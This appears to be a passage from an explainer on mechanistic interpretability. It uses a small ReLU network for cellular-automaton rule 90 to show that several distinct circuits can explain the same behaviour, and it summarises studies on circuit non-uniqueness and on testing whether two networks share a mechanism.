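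The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. The researchers also found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in language models, but think that anyone who expects this should explain why.

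For a network trained on a local rule, the problem is immediate, because rule 90 is the XOR of the left and right cells. Here is a network for it with four hidden units, where L and R are the two cells:

```
a = ReLU(L + R)      b = ReLU(L + R − 1)
c = ReLU(L − R)      d = ReLU(R − L)

The next state is live if  a − 2b + c + d  is above 1/2.
```

| L, R | a | b | c | d | a − 2b + c + d | Next state |
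|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Live |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Live |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |

If we remove *c* and *d*, *a* and *b* still give the right answer in every row by checking that at least one cell is live but not both. If we remove *a* and *b* instead, *c* and *d* also give the right answer, by checking for a live cell on one side only. Each pair is a perfect circuit, but they suggest different algorithms, and running the network on every row of the rule table doesn't distinguish between them. Similarly, the circuits that researchers have found in transformers trained on automata may be real but may be only one of several explanations that pass the same tests.

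One remedy is to require that everything outside a circuit has no effect. In the example, removing either pair lowers the total for a live cell from 2 to 1, so neither pair alone meets this requirement if we measure the total instead of the final answer. InterpBench includes a similar requirement in its training, at least for the final answer. This makes its planted circuits better defined, but also less like the circuits in ordinary networks, which may contain back-ups.

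Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view that accepts several explanations if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. The two explanations both predict its behaviour on the four rows of the table, but they can disagree on other inputs. If L and R are both ½, *a* and *b* give a live cell, as does the full network, while *c* and *d* give a dead one. Inputs outside the training data can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit that data equally well.

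Sometimes we may only need to know whether two networks work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test for this that doesn't require an explanation of either network. The test makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the internal activity of one network's variants is as similar to that of the other network as to that of the network they came from. If so, the two networks probably share a mechanism.

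The researchers first tested the method on 600 transformers built to follow six known algorithms for checking whether a list is a permutation. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list and 0.01 between those and the two that count. They then applied the method to pretrained models on the task with Mary and John. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to share a mechanism, as earlier circuit studies had found. Agreement between the Pythia and GPT-2 families averaged 0.13.

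If the test is reliable, researchers could study the smaller Pythia model and apply the explanation to the larger one, at least for this task, with direct evidence that the result carries over. The test still relies on correctly identifying the parts that don't matter. Life would be a good place to try it, because the test should distinguish a network that matches templates from one that counts neighbours.
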